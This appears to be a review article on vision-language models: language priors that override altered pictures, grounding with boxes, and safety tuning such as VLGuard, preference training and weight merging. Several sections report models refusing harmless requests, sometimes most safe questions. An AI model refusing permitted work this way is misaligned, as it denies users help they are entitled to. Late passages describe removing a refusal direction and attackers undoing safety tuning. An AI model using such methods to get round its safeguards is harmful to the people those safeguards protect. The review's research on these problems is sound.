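Suppose someone uses an image editor to give a peacock a third leg and then asks a model how many legs the animal has. The model's choice between "three" and "two" depends on its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier it makes the first answer than the second. The log-odds have two parts:

$$M = M_0 + G$$

Here *M* is the value with the picture, $M_0$ is the value without the picture's content, and *G* is what the picture adds. If "two" is a thousand times more likely than "three" without the picture's content, $M_0$ is −6.9. A picture that multiplies the odds of "three" by 150 gives a *G* of 5.0. *M* is then −1.9, so the model still answers "two".

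Such priors usually help. In an ordinary photograph, something that looks like a third leg is far more likely to be a branch or a shadow than a real leg. A prior becomes a fault when the picture clearly shows something unusual and the model still gives the usual answer.

### Counting in altered pictures

To build their test, Vo and colleagues had one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each from the side, then add a leg. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each in three sizes. They made similar changes to logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and added grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The full set has 1,392 images. The questions are worded neutrally.

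The five models gave the right number of legs 2.1% of the time, and two of them never did. Over the whole test, 75.7% of answers matched the wrong answer the researchers predicted, such as "four" for a five-legged dog. The overall accuracy of 17% overstates how well the models did, because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score about 50%. Average accuracy on the other six subjects is 11%. Some of the tasks are hard for people too. Volunteers working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

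*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier for people by using mostly small numbers and pictures that were all checked by hand. Each of its 554 pairs contains an ordinary picture and an altered one, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Twenty-five people looked at each picture for a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count, which would be unlikely if they simply counted badly.

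Recent models still have this weakness. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but was right about only 47.5% of the altered ones. The best result on altered pictures was 64.6%, from Google's Gemma 4 31B. These tests ran with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the models can do. However, switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points on average. Warning the models that the counts might be unrealistic raised the average for all 16 to 53.8%.

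The models gave the usual count more often when the editing had removed a part (64% to 67% of cases) than when it had added one (22% to 36%). An extra leg is visible evidence against the usual count, whereas a missing leg leaves only background.

Larger models are not reliably better. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to follow their priors more often than smaller ones. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in most model families but fell in Gemma 3.

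### Which part of the system is responsible

The image encoder seems to register the change. Simple classifiers that Vo and colleagues trained on the encoders' vectors got the leg count right 95.3% of the time. The classifiers might have learned to detect traces left by the image editor, but Alzahrani and colleagues also found signs that the information gets lost later. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35% more attention to the relevant parts of the picture when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Artificially raising attention to those parts improved 14 open models by an average of only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model, so too little attention is at most a small part of the explanation.

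Recognising a familiar scene plays a larger role. In Vo and colleagues' test, removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of predicted wrong answers. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, the gain was only 4.3 points, perhaps because a feather or a hoof is enough to identify the animal.

Showing that the expectation came from text is harder. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in their questions, for example "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change. They conclude that the expectation must have a visual source. But the result only means that a model doesn't need the name to recall the usual count. Once it has recognised a parrot in the picture, it can use anything it learned about parrots from text. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name into the picture lowered accuracy by two to six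 points, which they take as confirmation that the bias comes from text. The name could equally trigger associations learned from captioned images.

Both teams tested finished systems, and neither replaced only the language model to see whether the errors changed. The errors do follow what text makes likely, which confirms half of the upstream account's prediction. The other half, that changing the language model would change the errors, is still untested.

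### Right about the picture, wrong in the answer

Counting errors could still mean that a model misread the picture. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to separate misreading a picture from overruling it. They had models fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example, the caption is about women playing something on a beach, and the picture shows the women playing soccer while the men play volleyball. The researchers measured the strength of the prior as

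$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{text-only guess})}{P(\text{text-only guess}) + P(\text{right word})}$$

where both probabilities come from the same model without the picture. If it gives "volleyball" a probability of 60% and "soccer" 2%, the score is 0.97.

They also asked simple questions about each picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball. Sometimes a model answered all of these correctly and still filled in the wrong word. On items where a model had answered every question correctly, its final accuracy was lower when the prior score was at least 0.99, by 1.8 to 7.8 points across all five models.

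This evidence is thin for any single model. The gap of 7.8 points comes from one error in 43 items with weaker priors and ten errors in 99 with very strong ones. Pooled across all five models, the error rates are about 5% for weaker priors and 8% for very strong ones. A strong prior probably does sometimes overrule a correctly read picture, but most errors seem to arise earlier, when the model reads the picture. When models kept a wrong text-only guess after receiving the picture, they had correctly rejected the misleading alternative in only 16% to 30% of cases, compared with 53% to 61% when they corrected the guess. In the beach example, failing this check means agreeing that the women are playing volleyball. The prior may well influence that answer too, so the checks don't completely separate perception from expectation.

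Fang and colleagues also reworded captions, without changing their meaning, to weaken the prior. Replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her" could change the missing word a model filled in. They selected these examples to show that such changes happen, so the examples don't show how often they do.

### Why developers can't simply remove the prior

Text teaches a model much of what it needs to interpret pictures, which complicates the obvious remedy of weakening the language model's influence. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of replacement experiment that is missing for counting errors. They trained language models from scratch on different kinds of text, then turned each into a multimodal system with the same encoder, examples and procedure, so differences between the finished systems should come from the text.

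In one series of experiments, researchers trained 3-billion-parameter language models on 30 billion tokens each and varied the share of text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science. Performance on questions about pictures rose until this share reached about 75%. Text describing the visible world also helped, but a small amount was enough. The best blend contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The benefit on questions that need reasoning appeared with three different encoders. Basic perception depended more on the encoder and the fine-tuning examples.

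Average scores differed only modestly between blends, from 30.7% to 32.7%, and all runs used the same random seed, so nobody knows how much of that range is due to chance. Some of the gain may also have little to do with vision, because the paper describes how models can exploit language to answer visual questions. Still, the pattern across more than 100 experiments is good evidence that multimodal systems inherit useful abilities from text along with faults.

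Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, directly tested what happens when a system discards its prior. They estimated $M_0$, the model's preference without the picture, by replacing the vectors for image tokens with an average. They then scored answers by *G* alone, which is the preference left after subtracting $M_0$. Suppose a bus is yellow, but the model prefers "red" by 0.10 with the picture and by 0.25 without it. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a preference of 0.15 for "yellow", which corrects the error. But if the preference without the picture favours the right answer, the same subtraction can make a correct answer wrong.

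| Pairs of competing statements | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Attributes such as colour, only where the leftover preference was wrong | +7.7 to +17.8 |
| All attribute pairs | −4.9 to −0.3 |
| Direct contact between objects | −16.0 and −5.3 |
| All attribute pairs, subtracting only where earlier trials supported it | +1.6 to +1.8 |

The large gains in the first row can't be achieved in practice, because identifying those pairs requires the right answers. Selective subtraction is realistic but helps only a little. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the leftover preference may include some information about the picture, so it can't be treated as a pure language prior.

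Corrections inside the model also have to come early. Zhou and colleagues edited the visual signals at one layer at a time, with equal strength, and measured the effect on the final output. Edits up to a certain layer had 14 to 26 times as much effect as edits after it. The ratio is large partly because of the method, since they set the boundary where the effect stayed below a tenth of its peak. But the contrast also held on questions they had not used to set the boundary.

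### Three meanings of grounding

Researchers often propose grounding as a remedy, but they use the word in three senses. The broadest is connecting a language model to images at all, as Koh and colleagues did with FROMAGe. Every model in the counting tests is grounded in this sense, so that alone isn't enough. A narrower sense is tying words to marked regions of the picture, usually with box coordinates. The third is retrieving evidence, such as documents or reference images, and basing the answer on it.

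Almost all the evidence on grounding concerns image regions, and none of the studies reported here tests whether retrieval weakens language priors. Retrieval might even strengthen these priors for altered pictures, because an encyclopedia would also describe a peacock as having two legs.

### Training a model to mark regions

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, dispute the intuitive claim that region training, which teaches a model to locate objects, makes it less likely to mention ones that aren't there. They trace the claim to three 2023 papers by Chen, You, Pramanick and their respective colleagues. They object that the support came mainly from yes-or-no questions, although people mostly care about what a model writes freely, and that the usual tests rely on COCO (also called MSCOCO), whose photographs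 many systems have already seen in training.

The yes-or-no test, called POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and is scored by the share of correct answers. When the right answer is "no", the absent object is chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture. The last kind is the hardest, because a model is more likely to wrongly report a fork when the picture shows a plate and a knife.

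CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) examines captions instead. It compares the objects in a model's captions with lists that people made of what each picture contains:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

If the captions mention 12 objects and 3 of them are not in the pictures, CHAIR is 3/12, or 0.25. A lower score is better, but a model can improve its score by mentioning only obvious objects. Geigle and colleagues therefore also recorded coverage, the share of the listed objects that the captions mention.

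They built systems on three base models, Vicuna, Llama-3 and Phi-3, and trained four versions of each. They trained the first only on ordinary captions and questions. For the other three, they added 150,000 captions with boxes written into the text, 640,000 examples that match a description to a box or a box to a description, or both. They repeated this for Vicuna with a different connector. The table shows CHAIR as a percentage for short captions of pictures from Objects365, a dataset that covers 365 kinds of object and was not used in training.

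| Base model | No region training | Captions with boxes | Matching descriptions and boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Vicuna | 12.4 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Vicuna, different connector | 15.8 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

With both kinds of region training, Llama-3 improved by two points, while the other three systems changed by less than one point in either direction. The Llama-3 result could be a real benefit or chance variation between training runs. On MSCOCO pictures, where CHAIR was only 3% to 5%, region training brought no consistent improvement either. Geigle and colleagues reasonably conclude that region training has little to no effect on invented objects.

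The systems had learned to locate things. On one test, the Vicuna system matched 58% of descriptions to the right region, and adding captions with boxes to the other region examples raised this to 68%. But it invented objects about as often as before.

POPE scores did not improve consistently, but their pattern may explain the earlier claims. After training on descriptions and boxes, all four systems scored 3 to 8 points lower on Objects365 questions with randomly chosen absent objects, counting only kinds of object that MSCOCO doesn't label. On the hardest version of the same questions, they scored 2 to 6 points higher. A model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would produce this pattern, because it would correctly reject more of the plausible but absent objects and wrongly deny more of the objects that are present. Anyone who looked only at the hard questions could mistake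 this change for better vision.

Geigle and colleagues also had the models write a box next to every object they mentioned when answering. On Objects365, this lowered CHAIR in all eight comparisons, from an average of 13.4% to 12.3%. Coverage also fell, from 27% to 24%, so part of the gain came from mentioning fewer objects. The boxes often failed to prevent errors. One system described a woman who wasn't in a painting and supplied a box for her. In another picture, it correctly placed a box around a rhinoceros but called the animal an elephant.

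These systems were small and trained on less data than many others, and the researchers concede that more region training might still help. A result from Vo and colleagues offers some support for this. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, two models trained specifically to count, averaged 36% on the altered pictures, about twice the score of the leading general models. But they differ from those models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which part of their training made the difference.

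### Boxes as steps in an answer

A newer approach makes boxes part of the reasoning. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) created 23,028 training examples in which the model locates a series of objects before answering. For instance, to find the colour of a plate held by the woman beside a man, it locates the man, then the woman, then the plate. The researchers replaced an equal number of LLaVA's original training examples with these and retrained the model.

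They measured how often the answer was right, how often the box was right, and how well the two agreed. Their consistency score is the number of questions where both were right divided by the number where at least one was right.

| System | Right answers | Right boxes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, answer first | 70.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA 7B, box first | 59.4% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| LLaVA 7B after the new training | 74.5% | 63.3% | 58.1% |
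| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answer first | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, box first | 52.0% | 72.6% | 46.9% |

Asking an untrained system to locate the evidence first made its answers less accurate, even for Qwen2.5-VL, which placed more of its boxes correctly that way. Some of this loss may come from trouble with the unusual answer format. The new training removed the loss and greatly improved the boxes, but it raised answer accuracy by only 4.5 points. The test questions were made in the same way as the training examples, and Wu and colleagues did not train a copy of LLaVA on the same questions without boxes, so even that gain may have come from practice with this kind of question rather than from the boxes.

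In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without modifying them, giving them altered pictures along with a crop of the relevant region or a panel that magnified it. Their questions stated the usual fact first, which makes the test harsher than everyday use. But they already knew where the alteration was, and a real system would rarely get help targeted so precisely.

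Crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, from 46.7%, and magnified panels raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8 points, from 46.6%. For the six open models, the better of the two aids changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. Averaged over all eight models, crops lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and panels by 0.2. Crops added 4.4 points on questions about common objects, such as the colour of a basketball, but every aid lowered accuracy on counting questions by at least 3 points. Sun and colleagues also drew boxes on the pictures, but they did not complete those runs for every open model, so there is no comparable overall result for boxes.

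Letting a model crop and enlarge pictures has so far helped little, partly because it may not use these tools. In Vo and colleagues' test, o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions, and having them raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 25.1%.

### Solved examples in the prompt

A method without boxes produced much larger gains. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed solved examples before each question, such as pictures of a five-legged dog and an ordinary parrot with their leg counts. Sixteen examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on altered pictures by 27.2 points and changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 2.9 points. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures, while much smaller versions gained less. Because the examples don't change any weights, the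 larger models must already have had most of the visual ability they needed.

Vo and colleagues had found that such examples did not help, and that some reasoning models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two studies tested different models and may have chosen their examples differently. Wang and colleagues mixed altered and ordinary pictures and balanced the right answers, so a model could not score well by repeating the most common answer.

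Part of the improvement may come from a shift in which answers the models favor, not from closer inspection of the pictures. If half the animals in the examples have an unusual number of legs, a model may become more likely to give unusual counts. On counting questions, the examples raised the two largest models' accuracy on altered pictures by 29 and 33 points, but lowered it on ordinary pictures by 6 and 7. At those rates, the examples improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures are altered. They could help someone who inspects products for defects, but would lower overall accuracy on everyday photographs, where such oddities are rare.

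### Social bias and offensive text

None of the studies reported here measured whether grounding reduces social bias or offensive text, and their measures would mostly miss both. CHAIR checks only whether the objects a caption mentions are in the picture, so a caption that insults someone in the picture could get a perfect score.

Boxes also probably won't help much when a question asks which of two strangers is more trustworthy, because no region of the picture contains the answer. Adding a picture to such questions made most systems in *CSR-Bench* more likely to judge, and drawing attention to a face could make that worse. Grounding seems more promising when the picture contains the evidence, such as a name badge that identifies a woman in a white coat as a doctor.

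Geigle and colleagues' systems would suit a direct test because the versions of each system differ only in their region training. Researchers could give each version the *CSR-Bench* questions and compare how often it declines to judge. To test for offensive text, they could have each version caption the protest photographs from *ToViLaG* and ask people to rate the captions with the photographs in view.

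## What curated instruction data and safety tuning remove

Training on examples of the behaviour developers want deals more directly with harmful requests and stereotypes than teaching a model to mark regions. But ordinary helpful examples rarely reward refusal, so even excellent ones may not teach a model when to decline. In *LAMM*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled 186,098 image examples of four kinds: everyday conversations, factual conversations, detailed descriptions and standard vision tasks such as counting. This kind of curation aims to make models more skilled, and none of the four kinds is devoted to refusal.

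### VLGuard's three thousand examples

Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset to supply the missing refusals. Its 2,000 training pictures come from public collections and cover privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged whether each picture was harmful and wrote the requests and answers. For each of the 977 harmful pictures, it wrote one request and an answer explaining what is wrong with the picture. For each of the 1,023 harmless pictures, it wrote one acceptable request and one harmful one, with an answer to each, bringing the total to 3,023 request-answer pairs. Because each harmless picture appears with both kinds of request, a model has to use the request to tell when to decline.

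These pairs make up less than half a percent of the examples when mixed into the second stage of LLaVA's training. Zong and colleagues also used them in a separate round after training, together with 5,000 ordinary examples. That round took less than an hour on two processors for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The first two columns of results come from VLGuard's own test set of 1,000 additional pictures.

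| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests about harmless pictures answered | Requests about harmful pictures answered | XSTest unsafe questions answered | XSTest safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 72.6% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 17.6% |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples afterwards | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| VLGuard alone afterwards | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.4% |

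Adding refusals reduced unsafe answers far more than cleaning the data, which had left the same model answering 22.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions. The model also became better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones, with *d′* rising from 1.98 for the original to about 2.7 with VLGuard mixed in. The mixed version did better than Vicuna, its base model, on both kinds of XSTest question.

The last row shows that the model refused more than half of the safe questions when trained on VLGuard alone. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples prevented most of these refusals, and text-only examples worked about as well as ones with pictures.

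Zong and colleagues also tried the reverse substitution, replacing VLGuard with text-only safety examples. The model then refused all of AdvBench's typed instructions but still answered 85% of harmful requests about harmless pictures. Those requests were harmful in their wording, so the presence of a picture was enough to keep the newly trained refusals from working. This supports the image-input account and means that developers can't rely on text-only examples to protect a system that accepts images.

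VLGuard had little measurable effect on ordinary ability. The average score on four picture benchmarks went from 61.4% to 62.8%, and three people who compared answers to harmless requests showed no clear preference between the old and new versions. But they judged only 30 requests per model, which is too few to reveal a moderate loss. GPT-4V wrote the test requests by the same procedure as the training requests, so the near-zero rates show how well the model learned this kind of example.

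### The same data with a different result

Lee and colleagues also trained their systems on VLGuard, and they tried preference training as well. In preference training, each example has a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. They used direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

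Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability before this training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. For these runs, Lee and colleagues switched to Tulu 2 as the base model because LLaMA-2-Chat had already had preference training for safety.

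| Base model and safety training | Unsafe answers, typed requests | Unsafe answers, with pictures | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Tulu 2, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
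| Tulu 2, text-only preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| Tulu 2, preferences with pictures | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

Mixing in VLGuard nearly eliminated unsafe answers to requests with pictures, but the model still answered 44.8% of text-only requests unsafely. That average again mostly reflects WildJailbreak, the harder of the two tests. On SorryBench's plainer requests, the rate fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, reversing about half of the damage from joint training. The contrast with Zong and colleagues' good results on XSTest is therefore partly due to how hard the tests are.

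Training on VLGuard afterwards looks much worse in Lee and colleagues' study than in Zong and colleagues', probably because Lee and colleagues didn't include ordinary examples. They mention only VLGuard in describing this round, and their 73.2% refusal rate resembles the 58.4% that Zong and colleagues got without ordinary examples.

The drop in accuracy from 64.3% to 42.3% is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from one of three benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0% on MME, but by only 5 and 3 percentage points on the other two. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2% has mostly stopped answering in the expected form, perhaps because it refuses. It may still be able to interpret pictures, although a refusal is no more useful to the user than a wrong answer.

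The text-only preferences barely affected unsafe answers to pictures, which matches Zong and colleagues' result for text-only examples. Preferences with pictures worked much better but roughly tripled refusals of harmless requests.

### Merging two sets of weights

Lee and colleagues' preferred remedy is weight merging, a weighted average of a safety-tuned copy and a visual one. Both copies start from the same multimodal system, with weights $\theta_0$. If $\Delta_{\text{safety}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{visual}}$ are the changes that the two rounds of training made, the average is the same as

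$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{visual}}$$

With α at 0.4, the merged system has 40% of the safety change and 60% of the visual change. For the LLaMA-2-Chat system, this kept unsafe answers at 0.3% for typed requests and 0.7% with pictures, while accuracy recovered to 61.6%. The full safety change seems to have been stronger than necessary. Merging the safety-tuned copy with the unmodified starting system would show whether the visual copy does anything beyond diluting the safety change.

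Merging worked less well with Vicuna as the base model. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 92.8% in the safety-tuned copy to 31.1%, but accuracy on picture questions was only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before any safety training. Lee and colleagues cite this experiment as support for merging, although a loss of nearly 12 points would rule it out for many products. They also chose α using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

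### Learning to refuse by surface cues

A model trained on VLGuard could learn shortcuts for deciding when to refuse. The dataset never pairs its harmful pictures with a legitimate request and a helpful answer, so a model could learn to object whenever a weapon appears, whatever the user asks. The harmful requests may also share phrasing, because GPT-4V wrote them all from one general prompt. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Safety Mirage* (Yiwei Chen and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that safety fine-tuning often ties refusals to superficial patterns in the text.

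The results above fit that explanation. Training on VLGuard alone made LLaVA-1.5 refuse most of XSTest's safe questions, which are alarming only in their wording. In Lee and colleagues' mixed system, unsafe answers fell from 96.4% to 0.4% on a benchmark of mostly explicit harm, but only from 96.0% to 39.5% on SIUO, where the picture and the request are each harmless alone but dangerous together. There is also some evidence of broader learning, because LLaVA-1.5 still refused all the test requests about privacy-violating pictures after training on 500 VLGuard pictures with every privacy example removed.

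Yang and colleagues tried safety training on examples that contained no refusals. They generated 700 ominous pictures about AI risk, such as surveillance rooms with warning displays, and had GPT-4o-mini answer neutral questions about them. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the resulting 4,200 examples lowered its average unsafe-answer rate on three attack benchmarks from 38.8% to 14.2%. Training on VLGuard gave almost the same rate, 14.4%, but the model then refused 9.0% of ordinary picture questions, compared with 2.6% after training on the examples without refusals.

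They believe that exposure to threatening pictures makes a model more cautious in character. A simpler possibility is that the model picked up GPT-4o-mini's cautious answering style, since questions such as "What are your thoughts on this scene?" invite warnings when the scene is sinister. Training a version on cheerful pictures with answers from GPT-4o-mini would distinguish these explanations, but the paper's main comparisons don't include one. Either way, training examples that contain no refusals can evidently affect how often a model complies with harmful requests, and in this case it complied less often.

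### Safe and helpful in the same answer

A plain refusal gets full marks on most of the tests so far. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied VLGuard and other methods to Qwen3-VL-4B and used a stricter measure. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each answer for safety and helpfulness. To pass, an answer needed the highest safety score and at least two of three points for helpfulness.

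| Share of answers that passed | Original | VLGuard | Deng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that appear only in combination (SIUO and HoliSafe) | 43.9% | 40.8% | 53.5% |
| Harmless requests that look risky (MOSSBench) | 29.3% | 8.0% | 37.0% |
| Harmful requests with pictures (MM-SafetyBench) | 30.3% | 0.3% | 34.1% |

After tuning on VLGuard, Qwen3-VL-4B gave almost no answers that passed on MM-SafetyBench, the same benchmark on which VLGuard had almost eliminated unsafe answers in Lee and colleagues' system. The two results are compatible if the model mostly refuses without offering anything useful. VLGuard also lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's general ability score from 53.3 to 39.8, whereas Zong and colleagues found a negligible loss with LLaVA-1.5. A newer and more capable model may lose more ability when tuned on a few thousand short, uniform answers.

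Deng and colleagues' own method uses two copies of the model. The teacher copy receives a written note about what the picture and request show and what remains uncertain. The student receives only the picture and request, and writes an answer. Training then brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

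Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at token *t* of an answer with *T* tokens, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The student learns to respond as if it had the note. When the researchers shuffled the notes between inputs, most of the benefit disappeared, so the model was learning from the information in each note about its picture.

The method used 1,447 safety examples and 2,500 ordinary ones. General ability rose slightly to 54.5, but fell to 46.1 without the ordinary examples. This is good evidence that safety and helpfulness can improve together, although even in its best category, the improved model failed the combined standard on nearly half of its answers.

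### Caution that overrides the picture

Safety measures can also stop a model from stating harmless facts. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, once normally and once with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question without the instruction, but with it declined 32% of the questions in one general test and 56% in POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects.

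To check whether the model was still using the picture, the researchers compared its preference for the first word of its reply when given the original picture and when given a corrupted one. The picture affected this preference even when the model declined to answer. They then subtracted a refusal direction from the hidden states, which made the model answer again. They concluded that the model can see the answer, but a refusal mechanism stops the model from giving it.

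The recovered answers support this only in part. In the general test, suppressing refusal raised Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers from 63% to 81% and its wrong ones from 5% to 10%. On POPE, correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong ones rose from 3% to 33%. About half of the POPE refusals had prevented a mistake, which was the purpose of the instruction. The first check is also weaker than it looks, because a model that declines when a picture is unclear is using the picture too.

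Gupta and Chakraborty attribute the effect to safety alignment, but they changed only the prompt. Testing that claim would require giving the same cautious instruction to a model before and after its safety training. The experiment is better evidence about cautious instructions, which many companies add to their products, than about what safety tuning does to a model's weights.

### Gender bias in 22 assistants

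Safety datasets such as VLGuard include hateful speech but barely cover the milder stereotypes in ordinary answers. The broadest study of these stereotypes, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), covered 22 open assistants with 1 billion to 34 billion parameters. The researchers used 5,000 pictures of adults, balanced by gender, and used another model to exclude any that appeared to reveal the person's job. They asked whether the person had each of 20 personality traits and 21 work skills, and whether each of 40 occupations suited them. The assistants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A photograph can't show whether someone is stubborn, for example, so "unsure" was the sensible answer, but on average the model families chose it only 9% to 31% of the time.

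For each trait, skill or job, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for women and for men. They counted an item as biased if the difference had a p-value below 0.001 in a t-test. A model's bias score is the share of biased items.

The assistants linked "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" to men. They tended to link positive traits to women, with exceptions such as "humble". Every assistant was biased on more than 65% of the traits, and two reached 95%. Among skills, the assistants linked leading and working under pressure to men, and communicating, multitasking, planning, consistency and following protocols to women. These associations only partly match the traditional pattern, in which people credit men with independence and women with concern for others.

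Gender associations for occupations followed the American labour market more closely. The assistants associated men most strongly with the jobs of construction worker, labourer, carpenter, mechanic and chief, and women with those of hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary and receptionist. Three InternVL2 models were biased on more than 80% of the occupations, while most LLaVA-1.5 models stayed below 40%. The base language model may explain some of these differences. The LLaVA-1.6 version built on Mistral was biased on 72% of occupations, while those built on Vicuna were among the least biased models.

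The researchers then tried to reduce the bias in five of the assistants. Except for the written instructions, all the methods used the same loss:

$$L = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

They trained on half of the traits, skills and jobs and tested on the other half. The table gives the average share of test items with significant bias and the change in score on two general benchmarks.

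| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – |
| Written instruction not to judge by appearance | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Trained vectors added to the prompt | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Removing 10% of the language model's components | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
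| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

The trained vectors gave the lowest bias scores, but they left the models barely able to interpret pictures, and a model in that state will treat women and men alike. The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, using either full fine-tuning for a stronger effect or LoRA for a smaller loss of ability. Fine-tuning worked best on InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models, where it halved the bias on traits and almost eliminated it on skills and occupations.

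In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five, fine-tuning increased the bias score. The researchers suggest that it was too aggressive for a model with little bias to begin with. The measure itself may also be responsible, since a t-test compares the difference between groups with the spread of the scores:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{women}} - \mu_{\text{men}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{women}}/n_{\text{women}} + s^2_{\text{men}}/n_{\text{men}}}}$$

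Here μ is a group's average probability of "yes", *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of pictures. Suppose training pulls every probability towards 0.5, and the gap between group averages shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 while the standard deviation shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. *t* then doubles even though the gap has halved, so the item is more likely to count as biased.

### Removing a tendency or suppressing it

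The loss in the gender study rewards a model for being equally likely to answer "yes" and "no" about everyone. It doesn't reward "unsure", so a model could minimize the loss while still judging strangers' characters at random. The researchers also noticed that training made all the answer letters more equally likely, whatever they stood for. That could explain both the lower bias scores and the worse results on general benchmarks, some of which also use multiple-choice questions. The test used new traits but kept a question format the models had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same assistants would write less stereotyped descriptions.

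A stronger test would be to fine-tune a model on multiple-choice questions and then measure bias in its free descriptions and in its vectors for image tokens. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found associations in such vectors that the assistants' answers did not show.

Refusal training usually aims to suppress harmful answers while keeping the knowledge behind them. A model needs to know what a weapon is to decline a request about one, and the same knowledge helps it answer legitimate questions. But the suppressed behaviour can return. Zong and colleagues found that attackers with access to the weights could make VLGuard-trained models more harmful again, though still less harmful than the originals. Yang and colleagues found an internal feature that became more active after their training, and removing it raised the rate of unsafe answers. In both cases, the training had added a safeguard to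 a model that could still produce harmful answers.

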